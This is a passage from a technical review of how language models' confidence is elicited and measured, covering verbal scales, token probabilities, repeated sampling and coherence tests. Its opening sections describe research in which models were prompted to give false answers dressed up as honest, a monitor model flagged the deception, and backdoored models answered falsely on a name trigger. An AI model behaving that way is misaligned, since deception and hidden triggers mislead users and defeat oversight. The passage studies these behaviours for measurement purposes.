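"Confidence" can also mean willingness to defend a claim. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, separated this meaning from probability by asking two questions after each answer:

- **Defensibility.** How confident is the model in defending the answer if someone challenges it? The prompt tells the model to judge how coherent and persuasive its reasoning is, not whether the answer is true.
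- **Truth.** What is the probability that the answer is factually correct? The prompt tells the model to ignore how persuasive the answer is.

The model chose one of ten categories for each question. The defensibility categories ran from "Barely defensible" to "Fully committed defense", and the truth categories ran from "Almost certainly incorrect" to "Almost certainly correct". The researchers converted the categories to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95.

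A liar can firmly defend a claim they believe is false, so deceptive answers are a good place to look for a gap between defending a claim and believing it. Three open models received five system prompts, three of which told them to give a false answer. GPT-5-Nano read each answer and its reasoning, but not the two numbers, and flagged the deceptive answers.

The table gives the averages for flagged answers to 100 ethical dilemmas. In both conditions the models had to give a false answer and make it look honest, and in one they also had to express maximum certainty.

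| Model | Defensibility | Truth | Defensibility with maximum certainty | Truth with maximum certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

In the same reply, the models rated their answers as almost certainly wrong but fairly defensible. Asking for more certainty raised the defensibility rating a lot and hardly changed the truth rating.

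The size of the gap partly depends on the prompt, which described the two judgements as independent and stated that an answer could be "highly defensible yet unlikely to be true". A model that follows this hint will produce a gap. The names of the output fields may also have contributed. The defensibility answer went into a field called "Confidence" and the truth answer into one called "Truth Confidence". The maximum-certainty instruction was to report the highest "confidence category" the model could justify, which is closer to the name of the defensibility field.

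Subtracting one number from the other is also a problem, because the two scales have no common unit. A 0.35 means "Low confidence defense" on the defensibility scale, which runs from almost none to a lot, and "Leaning incorrect" on the truth scale, which runs between two opposites. A positive gap therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model is more committed to its answer than it should be. Changes in the gap between conditions are better evidence, because each condition uses the same categories.

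### What the gap implies for prompts that say "confidence"

Asad and colleagues also studied deception that nobody had asked for, using scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure. For Qwen and GLM, answers that the monitor flagged had average gaps between +0.03 and +0.31. Unflagged answers had average gaps between −0.17 and almost exactly 0, so the models rated honest answers slightly lower for how defensible they were than for how likely they were to be true.

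These figures give a rough idea of the error that a prompt asking only for "confidence" could cause. Suppose a model's truth numbers are calibrated, but it answers such a prompt with its defensibility numbers. For honest answers, the largest average gap, 0.17, would add at least 0.17², or about 0.03, to the Brier score, and some of the gaps were close to zero. The error could be much larger for a false answer that the model rates as false. The probability for Qwen's maximum-certainty answers would rise from 0.05 to 0.85.

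The experiment shows that researchers use "confidence" this way. The defensibility question came from an earlier version of the prompt that had only one scale, and its answers were the "confidence" scores. Whether models interpret the word the same way is still untested, because no condition asked for confidence without explaining it.

The truth question is better for finding out what a model takes to be true. For Qwen, low truth numbers separated flagged from unflagged answers with an AUROC of 0.88 on one set of scenarios and 0.86 on another, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low defensibility numbers. The defensibility number seems to track what persuades people. Annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the scores, and in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher defensibility. The answers also differed in other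 ways, so this doesn't prove that the number measures persuasiveness.

The truth question has limits too, because careful wording can't reveal a doubt that the model doesn't report in any form. A Gemma model and a Qwen model trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a female name gave their false answers average truth numbers of 0.84 and 0.87.

### Instructions about tone

A system prompt often tells a model how to behave towards its audience, for instance as a friendly tutor or an authoritative expert. Such instructions can change the numbers even when the question about probability stays the same. One of the prompts in *Confidently Deceptive* told the models to be as confident and persuasive as possible, without asking for anything false. These were the changes relative to a neutral prompt, for answers that the monitor flagged under both:

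| Model | Scenarios | Change in defensibility | Change in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | DeceptionBench | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | MASK | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeceptionBench | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MASK | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | DeceptionBench | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | MASK | −0.03 | +0.01 |

Answers to the truth question can change with the prompt's tone. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they know, Qwen's truth number rose slightly more than its defensibility number, while GLM's numbers hardly changed. Unlike the neutral prompt, the persuasive prompt also asked for the answer the model believed to be factually correct, so tone may not explain the whole change.

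The truth number was much steadier when the models had to give a false answer. Telling them to make the false answer look honest, instead of stating it plainly, raised defensibility in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 0.26, but never moved the truth number by more than 0.03. This is a less demanding test, because instructions to say something false give a model an obvious reason to keep rating its answer as false.

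A comparison between signed and unsigned scales should keep the rest of the system prompt identical. Including a phrase such as "answer with authority" in only one format could easily produce a difference of 0.1 unrelated to the numbers on the scale.

### What probability words mean to a model

Many scales label some or all of their points with words, and the labels help only if the model understands them as intended. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate eleven expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale of 0 to 100. The models ranged from Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Each model rated every expression ten times.

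The prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 and added that a higher number always means more likely. The researchers included this instruction because models in preliminary tests sometimes reversed the scale. A signed scale might make the direction more obvious, since a minus sign suggests "no", but nobody seems to have tested this. Stating the direction explicitly takes only a short sentence on either scale.

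The researchers compared the models' answers with averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people. The models agreed almost perfectly with each other on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and gave most other words somewhat higher numbers than people did.

The largest difference between models and people was for "possible". The models' answers averaged about 51 and people's about 37, and answers varied more from model to model for this word than for any other. Some people take it to mean "not impossible" and give a number near 0, while others give a number near 50, so the human average describes neither group well.

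Petridis and colleagues found that models rated both positive words and negative words, such as "unlikely", higher than people did. The extra increase for negative words was about 2 percentage points. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and it was not significant when models also had to explain their answers. They call the asymmetry suggestive, which is weaker than the claim in their abstract that models show an upward bias for negative expressions.

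### Opposite words and the symmetry test

A designer of a signed scale will probably want to put "unlikely" and "likely" at equal distances from zero. That makes sense only if the probabilities the two words express add up to 100%. The table gives the sum of the average probabilities for each pair of opposites, and the last column gives the standard deviation of that sum across models.

| Pair of words | Sum for models | Sum for people | Variation between models |
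|---|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | 99.9 | 98 | 1.2 |
| very unlikely, very likely | 95.7 | 93 | 2.9 |
| unlikely, likely | 95.7 | 85 | 5.4 |
| improbable, probable | 91.3 | 84 | 6.9 |

The models came closer to symmetry than people did for every pair, but they don't necessarily understand the words better. The human sums are below 100, so a model whose numbers are all a little too high will have sums closer to 100.

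These results suggest labeling the ends of a −5 to +5 scale "impossible" and "certain" and the middle "even chance", since models agree about all three. For the points in between, "very unlikely" and "very likely" are safer than "improbable" and "probable", because the first pair is closer to symmetric and models differ less about it. "Possible" would be a poor label for any point.

A label can still conflict with the number next to it. Suppose a scale labels −3 "unlikely" and +3 "likely", and the linear mapping converts these to 20% and 80%. If a model uses "likely" to mean 75%, the researcher can't tell whether an answer of +3 reflects the word (75%) or the number (80%).

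The categories that Asad's group used for the truth question avoid most of this problem. They come in matching pairs, such as "Leaning incorrect" and "Leaning correct", and the prompt gives a range of probabilities for each one. With five categories on each side, they are close to a signed scale in words. There is no category for even odds, so a model that would answer 50% has to choose a side.

Models also interpret probability words differently in a sentence than in a list. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People did this too, but much less. If the meaning of "likely" depends on the statement it accompanies, no fixed table can convert a model's labels into probabilities exactly.

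### From a number to a word and back

The word study also tested how closely each model could convert a probability into words and back. The researchers drew a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase that describes that probability. In a separate query, they asked the model what number the phrase represents. They did this five times for each of 30 numbers, or 150 times per model, and recorded the distance between the original number and the final one.

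Some error is unavoidable when a model uses only a few phrases, because each phrase has to cover a range of numbers. If the model divides the scale into *k* equal ranges and converts each phrase back to the middle of its range, the average error is 100/(4*k*), which is 5 points for five phrases and about 2.3 for eleven. For comparison, two numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100 differ by about 33 points on average.

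If the error is larger than the limited number of phrases can explain, the model's conversions from number to phrase and from phrase to number don't match. For example, a model might call 70% "likely" but convert "likely" back to 85%. Petridis and colleagues compared the errors with baselines that separate this mismatch from the effect of having a limited number of phrases. Most models were coherent in both directions, and frontier models did well, but the results for a few models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

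The round trip is a useful check before using verbal labels with a particular model. A researcher could also replace a general conversion table with the numbers the model gives for each phrase. But passing the test shows only that the model uses the phrases consistently. A model that uses "likely" for 55% in both directions will pass, but it will mislead most human readers.

There may be little reason to choose words over numbers. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* uses a numerical rating because Tian and colleagues had found that numbers worked at least as well as phrases. Labels are probably more useful for explaining the points on a numerical scale than for replacing the numbers.

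### Whether wording effects carry over to newer models

A prompt that works well on one model may not work well on its successors, and the evidence on whether prompts transfer between models is patchy. In the word study, two small open models, Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, differed most from the human averages. Together with the round-trip results, this suggests that stronger models handle probability language more consistently.

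Large proprietary models do not always state more stable confidence when the wording changes. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model that Xia's group tested, had a robustness of 0.962 for stated confidence when the answer prompt varied, which is a spread of 0.038. The average spread for all the models was 0.014. GPT-4o also had above-average sensitivity, at 0.11, so its confidence may have varied more partly because it was less likely to repeat one number for everything.

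The separation between truth and defensibility also appeared in newer models. When Asad and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average gap was again positive for deceptive answers and negative for the others.

Asking for an explanation made most of the 19 models in the word study more consistent from one run to the next, but it moved the averages of different models further apart. For one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, even the number for "impossible" became much more erratic. A conversion fitted to one model's answers may therefore fail on another model, even when both receive the same prompt.

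## Stated numbers compared with token probabilities and repeated sampling

The scale and wording of a question can both change the number a model writes. Token probabilities and repeated sampling can give a probability without the model being asked for a number.

### From "True" and "False" to a credence

Suppose a model has to say whether the statement "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" is true or false, and its reply could begin in these ways:

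| Start of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "True" | 0.50 |
| "Yes" or "Correct" | 0.10 |
| "False" | 0.22 |
| "No" or "Incorrect" | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.16 |

The probability of "True" alone is 0.50. Dividing it by the total for "True" and "False" gives 0.50/0.72, or 0.69. Pooling the synonyms gives 0.60/0.84, or 0.71.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the pooled version. They start with the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" and add the probabilities of all the other ways of agreeing. The total is still too low, because some replies avoid the question, for example by stating that an AI can't discuss the topic. Such replies tell us nothing about how strongly the model believes the statement. They therefore leave these replies out:

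credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Using only "yes" and "no" approximates this, and they accept that only experiments can show how closely. They could also tell the model to answer only yes or no, but they prefer to keep the prompt unchanged because the instruction changes the text the model is continuing.

One weakness of the formula is that it ignores evasive replies, even when most replies are evasive. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and evasive replies 0.97, its credence is 0.67, based on 3% of its replies. The formula also leaves out hedged replies, which is Keeling and Street's objection to adding up tokens. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges on purpose, because they want to test whether a model's hedges match its credence, and that would be circular if the hedges helped to define it. But people usually express moderate credences by hedging.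 A model that writes "probably" half the time, "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 2% of the time gets a credence of 0.94.

The formula also can't detect a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. The credences for "true" and "false" add up to 1 by construction, so their sum can't be used to test coherence. The symmetry test still requires a separate question about the negation.

A more basic problem is that a model's probability of writing "True" need not equal the strength of its belief. A model with a credence of 0.7 that always gives the likelier verdict would write "True" every time, and the formula would return 1. Hofweber and colleagues find it natural for a more confident model to give "yes" a higher probability. If they are right, token probabilities should rank statements well but may still be badly calibrated.

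### Stated confidence and sampled answers in 2023

Training on human feedback could make this problem worse. Tian and colleagues explain that it encourages a model to give high probability to the answer people prefer, instead of giving each answer a probability that matches how often it is right. They found that Llama-2-70B's token probabilities were generally less well calibrated after such training than before.

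Their main experiment tested whether stated confidence could do better. Most of the models were closed and their token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. The experiment is still often cited as a comparison with token probabilities. The table shows the calibration error (their squared version of ECE), first for the sampled shares and then for a single stated probability.

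| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of 15 comparisons. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often lowered the error further. With four guesses, GPT-4's error on SciQ fell to 0.056.

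Part of stated confidence's advantage came from the overall level of the numbers, which recalibration can correct. After the researchers adjusted both methods with one fitted parameter, stated confidence had the lower (better) Brier score in 10 of 15 comparisons, but it had the higher score on TriviaQA for four of the five models. These models are also old, so the result is more useful as a historical finding than as a guide to current models.

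### The same answer in different contexts

A token's probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this affects comparisons with stated confidence. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set.

Each model first gave a short answer and a probability, using the prompt from Tian's group. To compute the answer's token probability, the researchers changed only the text before the answer. They kept the same answer, stated probability and judgment of whether the answer was correct. For an answer of several tokens they used the geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.

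| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The AUROC of the stated probabilities was 0.70 throughout. For the same answers, stated confidence therefore looks much better than token probability after a bare question and somewhat worse after the original prompt. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes where the 95% intervals excluded zero in both contexts. The same shift appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and in the original models when the scale for stated confidence ran from 0 to 100.

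A likely reason is that a model given only a question might begin with "The capital of Australia is" instead of "Canberra". The token score for "Canberra" is then low because of the phrasing, even if the model is fully confident in the answer. Consistent with this, the instruction to give only a short guess caused most of the improvement, while the request for a probability hardly changed the ranking.

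Much of the shift does not show up in ECE. The average ECE of the token scores was 0.31 after both the bare question and the original prompt, but the scores were generally too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Applying a mapping fitted in one of these contexts to scores from the other raised the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average, compared with using a mapping fitted in the same context as the scores.

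The problem may be smaller for true-or-false questions. When Kim and Kang listed the options and asked for a letter, AUROC shifted by only 0.04 on average, and the ECE shift was small for four of the five models. Normalizing over assent and dissent should help similarly, because it removes probability that goes to other phrasings. But Kim and Kang didn't test that formula, and Qwen3.5-9B still showed large ECE shifts with lettered options, so the prompt should stay the same whenever possible.

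The researchers also had the models rate answers supplied to them, which is closer to rating fixed statements. The right answer got an average stated probability only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two numbers were equal. Spelling made a larger difference, since on TriviaQA the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more than another accepted form. When the researchers used the alternative form, the wrong answers got slightly higher numbers than the right ones. Small models' stated probabilities for other people's claims may therefore depend heavily on how familiar the wording is.

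### Averaging over the numbers a model could write

Researchers can also combine stated numbers with token probabilities, as in the weighted average that Conde and colleagues suggested for ratings. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) propose a similar method for stated confidence, which takes the average one digit at a time.

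Suppose the first digit is 8 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4. The average first digit is 8.4, which contributes 84 because it is in the tens place. After writing the 8, the model gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1, so the average second digit is 4.5 and the result is 84 + 4.5 = 88.5.

This is an approximation, because the model might have chosen a different second digit after a 9. If it would then have written 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, the exact average is 0.6 × 84.5 + 0.4 × 91.5, or 87.3. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept such errors because an API (the interface through which programs use a model) normally returns probabilities only for tokens that could follow the text the model actually wrote.

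Their formula also assumes the number has two digits. If the model writes one digit at a time and might have written 100, the formula counts the leading 1 as 10, so a 20% chance of writing 100 adds 2 points to the average instead of 20. This could be a serious error for models that often write 100.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, including deciding whether a film review is positive. On that task, the model stated only eight different confidences, while the weighted method produced 630, which made it easier to choose a cutoff. To be right on at least 98% of the reviews they kept, a user had to set aside 39.7% of all reviews with the stated confidences and 28.1% with the weighted ones.

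The other gains were small. Averaged over the four tasks, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The weighting separates answers that had the same stated number but does little to reduce overconfidence.

Asking for more precise numbers in the prompt is a poor substitute. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) gave another Qwen-based model increasingly detailed instructions for calculating its probability. The number of different answers rose from 28 to 179, but AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

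### A signed answer may begin with its sign

If the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) treats a minus sign as a separate token, a model answering on a signed scale determines the sign of its answer before the size. The following example is derived from invented numbers, since no published experiment seems to have measured this.

A model has to rate a statement from −5 to +5 and must include the sign:

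| Sign | Probability | Digits that could follow | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.55 | 2 (0.2), 3 (0.5), 4 (0.3) | +3.1 |
| − | 0.45 | 2 (0.4), 3 (0.6) | −2.6 |

At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the most likely next token, so it writes the plus sign and then 3, which converts to a probability of 0.80. The average over the plus and minus branches is 0.55 × 3.1 − 0.45 × 2.6, or about +0.5, which converts to 0.55. The written answer looks fairly confident, but the model came close to giving an equally confident answer on the other side. If the true chance is 0.55, using the written answer instead of the average adds about 0.06 to the expected Brier score.

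Leaving out the optional plus sign can change the written answer from positive to negative. Suppose the probabilities of the complete answers stay the same, but the model writes positive numbers without a sign. The first token is then a minus sign with probability 0.45, or a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 0.11, 0.275 and 0.165. The minus sign is now the most likely first token, so the model writes −3, which converts to a probability of 0.20.

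| First token | Answer at temperature 0 | Converted probability |
|---|---|---|
| "+" or "−" | +3 | 0.80 |
| "−" or an unsigned digit | −3 | 0.20 |
| Sign and digit together, such as "−3" | +3 | 0.80 |

The average is 0.55 in all three cases. In practice, changing the format could also change the model's probabilities, so the example shows only the effect that token order can have.

Tokenizers differ, and a leading space or a different minus character can change how they split a number. Before using this method, a researcher should run the model's tokenizer on answers such as "-3", "+3" and "0", exactly as they would appear in the reply. Requiring a plus sign for positive numbers is a sensible precaution. A scale from −5 to +5 needs only one digit, which avoids the problems with second digits and with 100.

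Calculating the average requires the digit probabilities after both signs, but a normal reply provides them only for the sign the model wrote. With an open model, a researcher can start the reply with the other sign and read the next token's probabilities. Assuming the same digit probabilities after both signs can give the wrong average. If the signs are equally likely but the model follows a plus with 4 and a minus with 1, the correct average is +1.5, or a probability of 0.65, while that assumption gives 0.50.

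Repeated sampling estimates the same average without access to token probabilities. At a temperature of 1, with no other restrictions on sampling, each answer appears with the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the standard error of the converted average is about 0.09 after 10 samples and 0.03 after 100.

The average of repeated samples isn't always the best summary. For example, "The Nile is the longest river" may be true by one method of measuring and false by another. If the positive answers come from one reading and the negative answers from the other, an average near zero describes neither, and a clearer statement would help more than further samples.

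### Cost, access and models that reason first

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured cost as the number of tokens in the prompt and reply, relative to asking for a label alone. These are their results for Qwen3-32B without reasoning:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| One stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
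| Stated number weighted by token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses, each with a stated number | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |

Asking for two guesses gave the best AUROC and ECE with moderate compute. The authors recommend the weighted method because it scored best on another measure, the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers set aside. Joining the points on that curve differently changed the ranking of several methods.

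Agreement among four answers did badly partly because it can take so few values. More samples would help, but Beyazit and colleagues estimate that nearly continuous scores would take tens to hundreds of calls per question. The token probability of a yes/no decision, which takes one call per item, gave 41,671 different values across their 11 datasets.

Token methods often can't be used with closed models, whereas stated numbers and repeated sampling need only the text of the reply. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as services that don't return token probabilities. This can change and may differ between models, so users need to check the current documentation. Where a service returns only the few most likely tokens, a researcher can normalize the probabilities of the valid answers among them, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does for multiple-choice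 letters. An unlikely sign or digit may still be missing from the list.

When a model reasons before answering, the first token of its reply may be the start of an explanation, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* warns that its own first-token scores don't measure the probability of the final answer. Reading the answer token after the reasoning doesn't solve this, because once the model has written "so the review is positive", the label "positive" will be almost certain, even if other reasoning could easily have led the model to "negative".

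The classification study fits this explanation. With reasoning switched on, the AUROC of the label's token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance, while that of a stated number hardly changed (0.661 and 0.659). The full probability of answering "True" is an average over all the reasoning *r* that the model might produce:

P(True) = Σ P(r) × P(True | r)

A single run provides only one term of this sum. The same is true of a signed answer, because the model may settle on a sign while reasoning, before it writes the answer. Weighting the final tokens by their probabilities would then reveal little, so a researcher would have to sample the reasoning and the answer together several times.

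Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute because every sample repeats the reasoning. Compared with a label alone, with reasoning included in each case, adding a single stated number takes about 1.2 times the compute, and four samples with stated numbers take 4.9 times. The four samples raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.659 to 0.688 but left its ECE at about 0.22.

Reasoning may partly substitute for repeated sampling. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) treats both as ways of using extra computation to explore possible answers, and cites recent work in which reasoning improved the calibration of stated or token probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found no such improvement from step-by-step explanations, but the models they tested lacked today's training in reasoning.

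## Whether stated probabilities agree with each other and with behaviour

Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities agree with each other, and whether the model acts on them, without knowing the true answer. People often ask for a probability because nobody knows the answer yet. A statement about next year's inflation can't be given a Brier score until the figures come out, and a statement about what a defendant intended may never get one.

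### Negations and rival answers

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran the symmetry test on 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of them correct. In one set, for example, one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it was the correct one and whether it was not. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, which had reasoning switched off.

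| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

Most of Qwen's stated pairs added up to within 0.1, but the remaining 11.9% must have been off by at least 0.28 on average to produce the overall figure. The first-token probabilities leaned towards "no". By this measure, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

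A model can do fairly well on negations and still give rival answers too much probability in total. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

Stronger models may pass these simple tests. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed almost exactly to 1. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that seven recent models passed nearly all such checks, so Potash also gave them a harder one. Suppose a news source has a 0.7 probability of being careful, and its report has a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The probability that the report is true must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75.

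Potash showed the models short records, such as a source's past reports, and asked for each of these numbers in a separate call. The direct answer differed from the calculated one by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points near even odds. The models did worst when the records described the evidence in words and the target claim depended on several linked facts.

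He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate inconsistencies that change with the wording from ones that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26 in log-odds. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, so averaging over wordings should reduce GLM's gap more, although the margins of error overlap.

Within every model, larger gaps between two estimates of the same probability went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because when two such estimates disagree, at least one must be wrong. For the same reason, the test can detect errors even when nobody knows the answer. But the main comparison used only 90 items. The records also contained all the relevant evidence, so the comparison provides little evidence about questions that depend on a model's knowledge of the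 world.

### Asking about related statements together

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treated probabilities as betting prices and calculated how much a bettor could win from a model without risk. They asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to the adjacent range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor could buy one-dollar tickets on the two separate ranges for 78.3 cents, sell a ticket on the combined range for 81.7 cents, and keep 3.3 cents whatever happened.

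Their measure is the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, which here is 1.1 cents because the 3.3-cent profit is spread over three tickets. It is also the smallest limit on changes to each probability that still allows the whole set to be made consistent. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, but a forecaster who is certain of the wrong outcome can also be perfectly consistent.

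When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This doesn't show that the probabilities were more accurate, since a model that sees the whole list can make the numbers add up. A format that asks about a statement and its negation in the same prompt will therefore have an unfair advantage on consistency over one that asks about them separately.

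Small changes to the prompt made the answers less consistent. Adding a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" caused one of the largest increases in inconsistency. Repeating the question and averaging the answers reduced inconsistency only a little, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

### Suggestion by the answer in the question

Naming an answer in the question may make a model more confident in that answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility and expect it to be strongest when the model knows little about the subject. Their slides illustrate this with a model that is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident that he was born in 1990.

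One test of this idea used 1,000 trivia questions and added up Qwen3-8B's confidence in its own answer and in rival answers it had generated. If the model could recognize its own ignorance, the total should be near 1 for questions it can answer and near 0 for those it can't. If it were suggestible, the total should be higher for questions it gets wrong than for those it gets right. The totals were higher for wrong answers, and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on harder questions.

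This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A model that answers "yes" to anything it can't refute would produce the same totals, and the test had no condition in which the model judged an answer without seeing it.

Their correction divides the confidence in the main answer by the total for all the answers:

corrected confidence = *c* / max(1, *c* + Σ *wᵢcᵢ*)

Here *c* is the confidence in the main answer, *cᵢ* is the confidence in rival *i*, and *wᵢ* is a weight between 0 and 1. A separate small model sets the weights, which are low for rivals that repeat each other or are compatible with the main answer. The denominator is at least 1 so that the correction doesn't raise the confidence when the model gives every rival a low confidence.

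One trivia question asked what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with a confidence of 1.00, then rated nine rivals:

| Rival answer | Confidence | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
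| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Adding the 1.00 for the gun brings the total to about 5.9, so the corrected confidence is 1.00/5.9, or 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so the correction sharply lowered the confidence in a nearly right answer. This is still reasonable, because the model gave the same confidence to a bomb and a stash of drugs.

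The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated samples that agree with the main answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions when it wrote its confidence as a percentage:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.310 | 0.304 | 0.791 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| Stated confidence divided by the total | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.870 |
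| DINCO | 0.117 | 0.171 | 0.857 |

Dividing by the total improved both calibration and AUROC. No order-preserving mapping of the original numbers could improve AUROC, so the rivals provide information that the first answer lacks.

The method worked less well for GPT-4.1 when the researchers used only its written replies. On hard factual questions, DINCO had a lower ECE than repeated sampling (0.161 compared with 0.220) but a much lower AUROC (0.605 compared with 0.750). This may be because GPT-4.1 can give high confidence to many conflicting answers. When asked how many years a Tunisian mufti had served, it gave eight of ten different numbers a confidence of 1.00 and the other two 0.80. If a model does this for every question it finds hard, dividing an answer's confidence by the total gives roughly 0.1 each time, so the result can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

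### Correcting signed answers

Nobody seems to have tested these corrections on a signed scale. Applying them would mean converting the signed answers to probabilities before dividing by the total. Suppose a model rates three mutually exclusive answers at +0.8, +0.4 and −0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. The linear mapping converts these to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, which add up to 1.70, and dividing by that total gives 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06. Dividing the signed numbers by their own sum of 0.4 would give the first answer a meaningless probability of 2.

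With only a statement and its negation, it is easier to flip the sign of the second answer and average the two. Suppose a model answers +80 to "This vase was made before 1600" and +40 to "This vase was not made before 1600", on a scale from −100 to +100. Flipping the second answer gives −40, and averaging that with +80 gives +20, or a probability of 0.60.

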